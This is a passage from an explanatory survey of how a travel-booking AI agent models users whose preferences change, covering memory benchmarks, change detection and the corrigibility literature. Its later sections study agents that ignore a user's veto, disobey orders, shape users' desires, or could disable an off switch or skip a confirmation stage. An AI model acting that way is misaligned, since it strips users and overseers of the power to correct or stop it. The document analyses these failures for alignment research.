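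t* = ln(1 − c/L) / ln(1 − h)

If a mistake has a penalty of 10 and a question has a burden of 1, the agent should ask again once the probability falls below 0.9, after about three and a half months. If the penalty is 100, the threshold is 0.99, and the agent should ask again after about ten days. The table gives the waiting times for two other rates of change, with the burden of a question still set at 1.

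| Chance of change each month | Mistake costs 10 | Mistake costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 35 months | 3.3 months |
| 3% | 3.5 months | 10 days |
| 10% | 1 month | 3 days |

This calculation assumes that the user's answer is true and fully repairs the error. If she noticed only 80% of the changes in her own preferences, asking would first become worthwhile after 4.4 months, because each question would prevent less harm. The calculation also covers only one booking. An answer that will guide several trips is more valuable, so the agent should ask for it sooner.

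The agent can estimate h from its records. If its customers changed their home airport 12 times in 4,000 customer-months, its estimate is 0.3% a month. It should keep separate rates for different kinds of belief and, if it has enough data, for different kinds of people, since students probably move more often than homeowners.

The chance of change may also depend on how old the belief is. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, describe a more flexible formula from earlier work:

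w(t) = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

With κ = 1 and η at about 33 months, this is the same as a constant risk of 3% a month. If κ is below 1, the risk falls as a preference ages, which would suit someone who tries many things and sticks with a few. If κ is above 1, the risk rises with age.

In Lam and colleagues' design, t is the time since the system last retrieved the memory, and the system deletes or archives memories whose weight falls too low. This measures how useful a memory has been lately, not how likely it is to be true. An assistant that looks up an old address every week would treat it as fresh, even if the user moved a year ago. It might also discard the memory of a nut allergy that hadn't come up for a year. To judge whether a belief is current, the agent should measure t from the last time the user confirmed it. If the belief is then unlikely to still be true, the agent should check it before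 relying on it.

### Signs of change in what the user chooses

A user's choices can reveal a change before the agent is due to ask. *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhang and Zeng, 2025) describes a system that compares a short-term average of a user's behaviour with a long-term one. When the two averages diverge, the system treats this as a sign that her preferences have changed.

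Suppose the agent scores each trip 1 if the traveller picks a direct flight and 0 if she picks the cheapest. The short-term average covers her last three trips. The long-term average is updated after each trip to 80% of its old value plus 20% of the latest score. After ten trips on the cheapest flight, both averages are zero, and then she starts flying direct.

| Direct flights in a row | Short-term average | Long-term average | Gap |
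|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

If the agent flags a change when the gap exceeds 0.3, it will do so on the second trip. If she had taken one direct flight and gone back to cheap ones, the gap would have peaked at about 0.2, too small to flag. Sun and colleagues also divide the gap by how much the averages normally vary, so that the agent doesn't flag a fickle user every week. Their system tracks a user's preferences for the style of replies, such as length and formality. They tested it by scoring answers to questions about long conversations, which is only indirect evidence that it catches real changes.

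An agent that uses Bayes' rule can get a similar effect by allowing for change in its calculations. Before each new observation, it moves a little probability from every account of the user to the others:

b⁻(θ) = Σ P(θ | θ′) · b(θ′)

Here P(θ | θ′) is the chance that θ now describes a user whom θ′ described last time. The agent then applies Bayes' rule to b⁻ as usual.

Suppose she takes one trip a month and picks the flight that fits her main concern 80% of the time. After ten cheap flights, an agent that assumes she never changes puts the odds that price matters most to her at about a million to one. Each direct flight divides those odds by four, so the agent needs eleven in a row before it concludes that time matters more. An agent that allows a 3% chance of change each month never becomes so certain. After the same ten cheap flights, it gives a probability of 0.01 that time matters most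 to her. This rises to 0.14 after one direct flight, 0.44 after two and 0.76 after three.

*Change-point detection* also estimates when the change happened. For each possible date, the agent calculates how likely her choices would be if she had cared most about price before it and about time after it. If she has taken ten cheap flights followed by three direct ones, and her priority changed once, there is a 61% chance that it changed just before the first direct flight, a 15% chance that it changed one flight earlier, and a 15% chance that it changed one flight later. With a likely date, the agent can look for a cause, such as a new job that month, and knows which of her past choices to discount.

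All of these methods can mistake a run of work trips for a change in the user, unless the agent compares each trip with earlier ones of the same kind. They are also slow to detect a change in someone who flies three times a year.

### Inferring a change from one remark

A single sentence from the user can make an agent's old belief about them doubtful, even if the sentence doesn't mention the subject of that belief. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant that he enjoys cycling to work every day. Months later, without mentioning cycling, he writes that he broke his leg playing basketball and asks how to recover. The assistant should no longer plan a cycling commute for him.

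They call this an *implicit conflict*. Given ordinary knowledge of the world, the later remark makes the earlier belief invalid, although the user never withdraws it. They distinguish two types:

- In a *co-referential* conflict, both remarks concern the same attribute. A user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up the utilities in a new flat in Portland.
- In a *propagated* conflict, a change in one attribute undermines a belief about another, as the broken leg does with the commute. A flight assistant would face this type if a traveller who always takes cheap midweek holidays in term time mentioned that her daughter was about to start school.

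Chao and colleagues built a test from 400 such conflicts. A language model wrote each pair of remarks, another checked that the conflict was real and implicit, and human experts reviewed the results. The researchers then hid the two remarks among unrelated conversations, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They asked three questions about each conflict, making 1,200 in total:

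1. *State resolution* asks directly about the old belief: does the user still cycle to work?
2. *Premise resistance* takes the old belief for granted: since he cycles every day, can the assistant write a maintenance plan for his bike?
3. *Implicit policy adaptation* mentions neither remark: can the assistant suggest a commute for this week?

A language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders 95.8% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, for co-referential conflicts before the slash and for propagated conflicts after it.

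| | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from February 2026, did best of the nine models tested without a memory system. It usually recognized an outdated belief when asked about it, but when a question assumed the same belief, it usually answered as if the belief were still true. This matters because people's requests often contain assumptions. For example, a traveller who asks for "a taxi to the usual airport" may not have considered whether that airport is still the nearest.

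LightMem, an existing memory system, often answered wrongly even when its search found the newer remark. For the false-premise questions, the search found it 77.5% of the time, but 99% of those answers were wrong. For ordinary requests, the search found it 67.8% of the time, and 78.6% of those answers were wrong. The problem could have been fixed earlier, when the newer remark arrived. The old remark was then among the three most similar memories in 60.5% of cases, but the system marked only 3.3% of those old memories for updating. It therefore kept both remarks, with no indication of which was current.

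CUPMEM, the prototype that Chao and colleagues built, settles such conflicts when new information arrives:

1. It extracts any facts about the user that may have changed.
2. It looks for old beliefs on the same subject, and on subjects that the change might affect. A new address, for example, leads it to check beliefs about commuting.
3. A language model decides whether to keep each old belief, mark it as stale, replace it or mark the current state as unknown.
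4. When the user asks for something, the system bases its answer on active beliefs only, and rejects any assumption that relies on a stale or unknown one.

This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, with the largest gains on false premises. On ordinary requests, the prototype still scored only 32% and 43%, below what Gemini scored without a memory system. Ordinary requests are the closest of the three to what a flight assistant usually faces, since few users would ask it whether an old belief is still true. The same team designed both the test and the prototype, although it fixed CUPMEM's categories beforehand and built them separately from those used to write the test.

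Some of the conflicts are also less certain than the scoring implies. In one, a user who had settled in Portland finds that dry heat has driven a scorpion indoors and into his boot. The answer scored as correct is that he no longer lives in Portland, but he could be on holiday. An agent should become less confident in its old belief and, if the stakes are high, ask him whether he has moved. A broken leg heals, so an agent that deletes its belief that the user cycles to work will be wrong again in the spring. It would do better to suspend the belief and set a date to check it.

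### Keeping the history of a belief

An agent can handle these cases better if it stores more than the belief itself. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, train a language model to read a user's history and write a record for each belief, with four fields: the claim, the evidence for it, its scope and its status. A flight assistant's record might look like this:

likes early flights | evidence: messages 12 and 40 | scope: holidays | status: active

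The status can also be *superseded*, if the user now wants something else, or *retracted*, if she has asked the assistant to stop using the information. A retracted belief may still be true. A traveller who tells her assistant to stop bringing up her fear of flying may still be afraid. Lu and colleagues also distinguish both cases from a correction, where the agent was wrong about the user in the first place.

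Two agents used the records to answer PersonaMem-v2, a set of 5,000 multiple-choice questions about users whose preferences change. They answered 54% and 48% correctly, compared with 49% and 44% using the best other compact memory system. Giving them the whole history raised their scores to 57% and about 53%, but required about sixty times as much text.

Most of the gain came from choosing beliefs relevant to the request. When the model writing the records was not given the request, accuracy fell to about 40% and 34%. Removing the evidence, scope and status fields throughout training lowered accuracy by only 1.3 and 1.9 points. Leaving out the training examples about updating beliefs raised accuracy slightly with one agent and lowered it slightly with the other.

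A smaller, direct test of status used ten questions of each kind. Both agents answered nine out of ten correctly when a preference had changed, but only one or two out of ten when the user had retracted it. All ten records correctly marked the retraction, so the agents had the information and ignored it, much as the model using LightMem did. One agent also struggled with scope, answering only two out of ten correctly when a preference applied only when a partner was present and the user was alone. The other agent answered all ten correctly.

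Lu and colleagues justify their design with the Bayesian calculation in which desires change, but their records contain no probabilities. To apply the decay formula, an agent can take the date of the last confirmation from the evidence field, and it would have to estimate the rate of change separately.

*VitaBench 2.0*, a test by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), measures whether agents can act on changing preferences over a long series of tasks. It has 56 invented users with more than 2,000 preferences between them. The agents order deliveries, arrange visits to local businesses and book travel. Between tasks, a user may gain, lose or modify a preference. Some changes show in conversations or purchases, while others follow from events, such as the end of a pregnancy. About a fifth of the recorded behaviour, such as orders placed for somebody else, is misleading.

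Claude Opus 4.6, the best model tested, completed 50% of the tasks on average when it could see the full history, but succeeded in all four attempts on only 34%. Its average fell to 45% when it relied on a summary it rewrote after each batch of interactions, and to 43% when it searched stored records for text similar to the request.

Models generally performed worse as users moved through their tasks. Outdated beliefs may be part of the reason, but later tasks also have longer histories, and the trend doesn't separate the two effects. Knowing users' current preferences would not fully solve the problem, because even the best family of models averaged only about 53% when given the correct ones.

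One user's record shows more directly how old preferences interfere. In March 2027, on the test's invented calendar, she gives up spicy food for light Cantonese dishes. In September she asks for a Cantonese dessert, and the search system's top result is a spicy Sichuan meal from 2023, because the system ranks records by similarity, regardless of whether they are still current. The rewritten summary included the fact that she had completely stopped eating spicy food. Over her 20 tasks, the summary's average score was 0.18 higher than the search system's. Across all users, the gap was much smaller for most models, and some models did better with search.

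### When only the record has changed

Rewriting a summary helps remove outdated preferences, but it can also distort ones that haven't changed. Lam and colleagues give an invented example of a user who says "I like mild spicy food." The system first shortens this to "likes spicy food", and a later rewrite turns it into "loves very spicy food". The agent then recommends wings made with one of the world's hottest chillies. This could plausibly happen because each summary starts from the previous one, so once the word "mild" disappears, no later rewrite can recover it.

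Losses from rewriting accumulate, as changes in the user do. If each rewrite has a 2% chance of dropping a qualification, the probability that the qualification survives 50 rewrites is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. The agent's beliefs about the user can therefore become very inaccurate even if the user hasn't changed.

As a remedy, Lam and colleagues propose keeping an unaltered log of what the user said and periodically checking the summary against it. They argue that if each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, the total can grow to T · ε after T rewrites. Checking every N rewrites limits the total to roughly N · ε, provided that each check brings the summary back close to the log. In the example, checking every ten rewrites would keep the qualification's chance of surviving between checks above 0.8. Lam and colleagues report no experiments and offer this as a design to test.

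Their design also rejects any new memory that contradicts established core facts, to keep errors out. But a real change of address contradicts an established fact too. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that a strict filter may stop the agent from learning about genuine changes, and that distinguishing them from drift is an open problem. The agent can at least check the log. If it finds no message that supports the new version of a belief, the system probably introduced the change itself.

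Storing a preference can also strip away its context, so that the agent applies it where it doesn't belong. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied this with 105 professional tasks in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*. In one task, the agent has to merge a large product catalogue, and its memory includes the user's habit of skimming novels. The agent chooses a quick check of the data when the task calls for a thorough one.

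Across eight models, memories of irrelevant personal preferences made 38% to 83% of important settings worse than they were without any memories, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. These are worst cases, since the researchers repeatedly revised the scenarios to maximize the effect. Some scenarios also used similar words in the memory and the task. When the researchers swapped in memories written for other tasks, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

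The effect persisted in three widely used memory systems, which often stored a preference as a general instruction without its original setting. If the Lisbon traveller says that she always takes the cheapest option on holiday, her assistant may store "always take the cheapest option" and apply it to a work trip. When she objects, the assistant may conclude that she has changed her mind. Recording where the preference applies would prevent both errors, if the agent acts on that record.

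### When the agent causes the change

An assistant that books someone's travel for years may change what she wants. If it keeps choosing business class, she may get used to the comfort and find economy unbearable. The assistant can then update its model of her correctly and serve her new desires well, even if she would never have wanted the change.

Micah Carroll and colleagues argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that methods which assume fixed preferences can reward an AI system for changing people in ways they may not want. In their model, the user's desires are part of the situation, so the agent's actions can affect them. The agent then needs a rule for which of her desires to count, because her present and future selves may judge the same actions differently.

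Suppose the assistant will book ten trips for a traveller who thinks business class is a waste of money. A cheap flight is worth 6 to her, and a business-class flight is worth 2 once she has paid for it. After two trips in business class, she would value it at 9. The table gives the total value of each plan under three rules.

| Desires that count | Ten cheap flights | Ten business-class flights |
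|---|---|---|
| Those she has at the time of each trip | 60 | 76 |
| Those she has now | 60 | 20 |
| Those she ends up with | 60 | 90 |

Counting her desires at the time of each trip gives the agent a reason to make her easier to please, though the method seems natural because the agent always serves the person she is at that moment. The incentive is even stronger if the agent counts the desires she ends up with, since her new preferences then apply to the first two trips as well.

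If the agent counts only the desires its user has now, it gains nothing by changing them. But it must also ignore changes she makes for her own reasons. In ten years it would still be booking for the person she is today, even if she had since had children or developed a bad back.

The agent could instead track the desires she would have had without its influence. This rule accepts changes that came from the children and the bad back, but excludes a taste for business class that the agent created. However, nobody can observe what she would have wanted without the agent. The rule also excludes influence she asks for, such as when a traveller who wants help to fly less would like her assistant to make trains more appealing to her.

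The agent could also avoid planning to influence the user by considering only the next trip. In this example it would book the cheap flight, which is worth 6 to her, while the alternative is worth 2. But if the airline offered free upgrades worth 7 to her, the agent would accept each one, and she would get used to business class anyway. The agent also couldn't save her airline points for a later trip she'd enjoy more.

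A more cautious rule permits a plan only if her present self and every later self the plan might create would consider it at least as good as some default, such as leaving her to book for herself. This rules out the business-class plan, but it may rule out almost everything else too, because a plan that changes her will often displease at least one of her selves. The agent could instead give one self the final say, such as the one who has had time to reflect, but then someone has to choose which self that is.

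Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of serving a person whose desires can change. They found that each either allows unwanted influence or makes the agent too cautious, and they suggest there may be no straightforward solution.

The methods for detecting change don't help much here, because a preference the agent created looks the same in the user's choices as one she developed herself. The agent can keep a log of the options it showed her and compare the bookings it made with those she made on her own. It can also ask her in advance which changes she would welcome. But her answer may depend on how the agent words the question, and her views about how she wants to change can also go out of date.

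## Choosing a goal when the model may be insufficient

An agent that judges its user model too poor for a decision must still act, often soon. When it is booking travel, for example, fares may rise or seats may sell out while it waits. The goal it should pursue in the meantime depends on how much a mistake would matter and on whether it doubts that its beliefs about the user are accurate, complete or up to date.

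### Five possible goals

Take the cheap and the fast flight home again, with a probability of 0.6 that price matters most to the user. The agent could adopt any of these goals:

| Goal | For the flight home | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the likeliest desire | Buy the cheap flight | A mistake would do little harm, or no question is worth asking |
| Serve every plausible desire | Look for a flight that is both cheap and fast | The agent knows which desires are possible but not which she has (accuracy) |
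| Do something reversible or partial | Buy a refundable ticket, or hold the fare for a day | A belief may be out of date, or she may spot a problem the agent can't foresee (currency, completeness) |
| Learn first | Ask her, or check her calendar | One missing fact would settle the choice (accuracy, currency) |
| Defer | Show her the flights and let her choose | She may have desires that the agent can't represent (completeness) |

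A flight that suits every account of the user the agent is considering protects her only against the agent choosing the wrong one of those accounts. The wheelchair user's assistant could find a flight that was both the cheapest and the fastest but might still leave her only 35 minutes to change planes. Asking her whether price or time matters more has the same weakness, because the agent wouldn't learn about the wheelchair from either answer. If she sees the flights herself, she can reject the short connection even though the agent never thought of mobility. Sparck Jones leaned towards the same solution for the client who asked about trains.

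Taking a reversible action can be better than asking a question. Suppose making the cheap ticket refundable lowers the user's utility by one unit. If price matters most, the ticket is worth 9 to her instead of 10. If time matters most, she complains, and the agent swaps it for the fast flight, which is then worth 7 instead of 8. The expected utility is 8.2, compared with 7.34 for asking the noisy question (7.84 minus the burden of 0.5). But a reversible action protects the user only if somebody notices the mistake in time. If she complains about only half of the bad bookings, the refundable ticket's expected utility falls to 6.6, and asking the question is better.

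### Where the verdict enters the agent's plans

*Goal reasoning* is the study of agents that form, rank and drop their own goals. Brameld, Castro and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules*, describe a system in which a human trainer corrects the agent's choice of goals. It runs on ActorSim, a toolkit from the US Naval Research Laboratory, which takes each goal through six steps:

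1. *Formulate*: create goals that the situation calls for.
2. *Select*: decide which of them to pursue now.
3. *Expand*: work out one or more plans for a selected goal.
4. *Commit*: choose a plan.
5. *Dispatch*: carry it out.
6. *Evaluate*: check whether the plan has succeeded or failed. After a failure, the system may try another plan, postpone the goal or drop it.

The trainer can step in at the first two. The system stores what it learns as *ripple-down rules*, if-then rules with exceptions. A flight assistant might start with the rule "buy the cheapest flight". When it does this for a work trip, the trainer objects and names a better goal. The system then shows the trainer the new trip beside an old one that the rule handled correctly, and the trainer picks out the difference that matters. The system adds the exception "if the trip is for work, buy the fastest flight" and stores the trip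 that prompted it, for comparison with later cases.

Brameld and colleagues tested this in a simulated city after an earthquake, where the agent sends out ambulances, fire engines and police. The trainer taught the agent on a small map with 5 civilians and then on a map of Kobe with 200, where it needed one more rule about blocked roads. The same rules then worked without further correction on a map of Montreal, where the system created 1,380 goals. A few corrections can therefore carry over to a new city, but the number of goals doesn't measure how well the agent chose among them.

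In this system the trainer makes the sufficiency judgement, and the agent never checks whether its own rules are adequate. An agent that made the judgement itself could use the same steps. If it judged its model of the user insufficient, it would formulate a new goal, such as finding out whether the trip is for work, and select that goal ahead of the purchase. In the rescue simulation, the trainer ranked rescuing people, clearing roads and putting out fires above scouting for information, which makes sense when delay can kill. But an agent buying a non-refundable ticket should usually gather information first.

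The trainer can build exceptions only from properties that the system already records. If a traveller's record has no entry for mobility, the trainer can reject the short connection but can't state the rule that explains why.

### Doing now what every account agrees on

An agent can start helping before it finishes learning. An *assistance game* is a model in which a person and an agent share one utility function, U(θ, a), but only the person knows θ. The agent chooses all its actions, including its questions, to maximize expected utility under its beliefs. It can therefore start with tasks it is sure about and ask questions when the answers are useful and easy to get.

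*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) compares this with the more common method of first learning what a person wants and then acting on the result. In one example, a robot has to bake a pie without knowing which filling the person prefers, and she is too busy to answer. It can make the dough, which every filling needs, and ask about the filling later. A flight assistant could likewise check the traveller's passport and find all the flights that reach Lisbon before her dinner, then ask whether she would pay more for a direct one.

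The early steps must leave the later options open. Buying the outward flight is right whether the user cares about price or time on the way home, unless the airline charges much more for two single tickets than for a return. The agent has to check that a step is part of a good plan under each account of what she wants, not only that she would be pleased with the step by itself.

Assistance games are hard to solve because the agent has to plan for everything it might learn. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw et al., 2025) trains an assistant to do this in the building game Minecraft. The assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the design, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰. Like AlphaZero, it searches ahead, using a neural network to predict the person's actions and the rewards. It did better than assistants trained by imitation or by reinforcement learning without planning ahead.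 In a study with people, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building. However, a misplaced block is much easier to undo than a mistaken airline booking.

### Letting the user veto

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an agent should let a person stop it. A robot is considering an action but is unsure of the action's utility U to the person. Doing nothing is worth 0. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person, who knows U, either lets it go ahead or switches it off. A flight assistant plays this game when it fills in a booking and shows the traveller "confirm" and "cancel" buttons.

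Let π(U) be the probability that she lets the action go ahead when its utility is U. The incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of the best choice without her:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

Suppose first that she never makes a mistake, so she confirms when U is positive and cancels when it is negative. Let G be the expected gain from good outcomes and L the expected loss from bad ones, both weighted by their probabilities. Acting at once is worth G − L. Waiting is worth G, because she prevents every loss. If acting looks better than doing nothing, waiting adds L. If it looks worse, waiting adds G. So:

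Δ = min{G, L}

The gain from letting her decide is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the reasoning is the same as for the value of information. The agent learns from her decision whether U is positive, much as it would learn from a free answer in Good's theorem.

Suppose a booking is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. G is 7 and L is 6, so acting at once is worth 1 and waiting is worth 7.

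Now suppose she presses the wrong button with probability e, whichever button is right. Waiting is then worth:

G(1 − e) − L · e = 7 − 13e

This exceeds 1 when e is below 6/13, or about 46%. An agent this uncertain should let her decide even if she is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. But as the agent grows more confident, it should tolerate fewer mistakes from her. When acting looks better than doing nothing, the limit on e is L / (G + L).

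| Agent's confidence that the booking is good | Value of acting at once | Value of a faultless veto | Highest error rate at which waiting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 46% |
| 0.90 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

If interrupting the user burdens her by half a unit, the limit in the first row falls to about 42%. In the last row, even a faultless veto adds only 0.2, less than the burden of interrupting her, so an agent that trusted its estimate of 0.99 would never wait for her. An overconfident agent will therefore ignore its user as well as ask her too few questions.

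*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the calculation to any set of beliefs and to different error rates for good and bad actions. (The loss term in its main theorem is misprinted. It should use the probability that the person is wrong, as the proof does.) Separate error rates matter for confirmation buttons, because a traveller who has tapped "confirm" two hundred times may tap it without reading. She then approves every booking, good or bad, so waiting for her is worth 7 − 6 = 1, the same as acting without her.

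For a noisily rational person and a belief in the shape of a bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula that separates the two influences:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

π′(U) is how quickly her chance of confirming rises as the action gets better, and P(C) is the probability that she overrides the agent's best guess. The second term is what the agent would lose if the veto were random, as if lightning had struck the switch. The first term measures how far her decision depends on what the action is worth to her, multiplied by the agent's uncertainty. If her decision had nothing to do with U, the first term would be zero and the agent would have no reason to wait. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

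A designer could make an agent more willing to wait by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. In the simulations in "The Off-Switch Game", this made the agent less valuable to its users, and the loss grew as the agent had more actions to choose from. The paper concludes that an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective, so calibration matters for control as well as for good decisions. It also acknowledges that its model is limited because the person's veto is the only source of information about U. With another source, an agent might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source, and then decide for itself.

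### When disobedience helps

A user may also give an order that the agent thinks is a mistake. Suppose an assistant is 95% sure, from a traveller's history, that she would prefer the fast flight, but she selects the slow one. If she selects the flight she prefers 80% of the time, the odds in favour of the fast flight fall from 19 to 1 to 4.75 to 1. The agent is still 83% sure that she selected the wrong flight. If either mistake would be equally bad, the agent will calculate that the fast flight is the better choice.

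Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, analyzed this situation. In each round a person orders a robot to take an action, and the robot either obeys or does something else. It learns what she wants from her orders. They call the extra reward it earns by not simply obeying its *autonomy advantage*, and they prove the following when the robot's model is correct:

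- A robot that acts on its average estimate of θ, after updating on her orders, never does worse in expectation than one that always obeys.
- This robot always obeys if and only if the person always gives the best order.
- Any robot whose estimate of θ converges to the truth eventually gains the greatest possible advantage. By then it obeys only when the order is the best one.

Obedience therefore has a drawback, which is greater for users who make more mistakes. The robot also learns more slowly from these users, because their orders are noisier evidence of what they want.

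The results change when the model is wrong. Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which the robot chose among ten actions and the person cared about ten features. When the robot's model left out some of these features, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than necessary but eventually gained the full advantage. They conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features. This conflicts somewhat with Bobu and colleagues' finding that a larger hypothesis space is more likely to contain a wrong account that fits limited data.

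They also recommend a simpler way of estimating θ, the *maximum likelihood* estimate, which picks the θ that makes the person's orders most probable and ignores the robot's prior beliefs. A robot that uses this estimate, with a cap on its size, obeys the first order whenever some θ makes that order the best one. No other robot that acts on an estimate of θ is more obedient to a first order. Having the wrong β doesn't change what the maximum likelihood robot does, because a different β only rescales the estimate and leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged.

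This property gives the robot a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless of its own estimate of what she wants. For each order, it checks whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to the same action. If the actions often differ, the robot's model probably can't explain her orders, so the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, the test helped when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't. The wheelchair user would trigger it at once, because the slow flight she always orders isn't the best choice under either account in her assistant's model. Without the test, the assistant would treat each of these orders as a mistake and book her a connection she can't make.

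A real assistant could also ask, "Did you mean the slower one?" For a single booking, asking is often the best response to a surprising order, but the model does not include this option.

### Does deference last?

In the off-switch result, an agent's deference depends on its uncertainty, which shrinks as it learns. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the resulting problem *fully updated deference*. An uncertain agent lets people stop it because they know something about their desires that it doesn't, but it would often do better to learn what they know and then act without them. Once it expects to learn nothing more, it has no reason to defer. If it foresees this, it may have reason to resist being stopped now.

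Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. When people try to switch it off, arguing that it can't be sure of the colour, it asks them for the colour and then goes ahead. The machine really is uncertain, but only about a detail, so the answer doesn't correct its larger mistake of wanting to fill the universe with paperclips.

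A booking assistant could be wrong in a similar way. After five trips, the wheelchair user's assistant was over 99.99% sure that price mattered most to her. If an agent that confident gains 10 from being right and loses 20 from being wrong, it should ignore her veto when it thinks she presses the wrong button more than about once in 5,000 times. Nearly everyone makes mistakes more often than that, so the assistant would treat "cancel" as an accident and ignore it.

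Stuart Russell, who helped write the off-switch paper, replied that an agent becomes certain of a terrible account only if its prior rules out the truth. He argued that designers should give it a broad prior, and that it will act cautiously and ask permission while it is unsure. Even if the prior omits the truth, he added, an account close enough to give the person 99.9% of the possible utility will still leave her much better off than she would be alone. Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops investigating when gathering more evidence isn't worthwhile, which can happen long before it is certain. He also doubts that anyone can yet write a rule for learning human desires that would end up close enough to them. According to Astral Codex Ten, the crux is whether the agent could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

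*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an ordinary programming error could cause this. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an early name for assistance games.) In a travel version of the paper's example, a non-refundable ticket is worth 2 if the trip is certain and −50 if the user may have to cancel, and the two cases are equally likely. A refundable ticket is worth 1. The agent's utility function is correct nine times out of ten. The tenth time, it has a sign error that makes the non-refundable ticket look worth 54 when the user may have to cancel.

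The faulty agent buys the non-refundable ticket whatever she says, because its utility function rates that ticket higher in both situations. This ruins 5% of all bookings and lowers the average value by 2.5. The other bookings can't make up for that, since none is worth more than 2. A stop button doesn't help if the agent treats the button as more evidence of what she wants. If the agent instead has to stop when she presses it, she can order the refundable ticket and press the button if the agent starts buying the other one, which raises the average to 0.9.

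That repair fails if the agent can find a way to buy tickets that skips the stage with the button. Carey considers rewarding the agent for accepting shutdown, but a large reward leads it to shut down even when it works properly. A reward that only makes up for what the agent loses by stopping may work, but even a trivial benefit from avoiding the button would undo it. Carey also criticizes Milli's test. Suppose the agent's database records refundable and non-refundable tickets as the same product. The user always orders the refundable one, so the agent predicts her orders perfectly and passes the test, but it then buys the non-refundable one every time.

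Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify, and an agent with no incentive to remove it. For an agent that books flights, the module could be a payment service that blocks every purchase until the user confirms it. The service doesn't rely on the agent's model of what the user wants, so it works even when that model is badly wrong.

In *Corrigibility* (2017), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that an agent doesn't need an accurate model of a person to predict that she wants it to turn off when she presses the off button, or that she doesn't want it to lie to her. The agent stops because she wants it to at that moment, not because it has learned something from the button press about the value of its plan. An assistant could know almost nothing about her taste in flights and still get this right. If its other beliefs are slightly wrong, it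 will help her correct them, because she would want that too. Christiano thinks assistance games don't tolerate such errors, since a small difference between what the agent infers and what the person would conclude on reflection can bring them into conflict.

Christiano's argument makes deference depend on a desire that nearly all users share, which is much easier to predict correctly than a particular traveller's needs. But the agent must still predict that desire correctly in unfamiliar situations. Christiano acknowledges that an agent that has learned to accept correction could fail to do so in circumstances unlike its training.

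A more radical position is that an agent's willingness to accept correction shouldn't depend on its uncertainty about what its user wants. Even if the agent knew exactly what she wanted, it wouldn't use that knowledge until she directed it to act, so no amount of further evidence would make it stop deferring. The disadvantage is that the agent would let a free upgrade expire while she slept, however sure it was that she would have accepted.

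None of these proposals has solved the problem. *Human Control* (2023) compared definitions and algorithms and found no method that gives a system an incentive to accept corrective instructions in all plausible toy examples. A flight assistant is unlikely to try to take control from its user, but it can ignore a cancellation or buy a ticket without asking. A confirmation step outside the agent prevents both if the user reads what she confirms.

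### Planning for the worst case

An agent can also guard against a wrong model when nobody is available to stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a stated goal as evidence about the desires behind it, and take into account the situations that the person had in mind when she stated it. If r is her instruction, the agent assumes:

P(r | θ) ∝ exp(β · U(θ, plan(r)))

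Here plan(r) is what the agent would have done in the situations the user considered if it had followed r literally. An instruction is likely if it would have led to good results in those situations. The agent can learn little from the instruction about situations she didn't consider.

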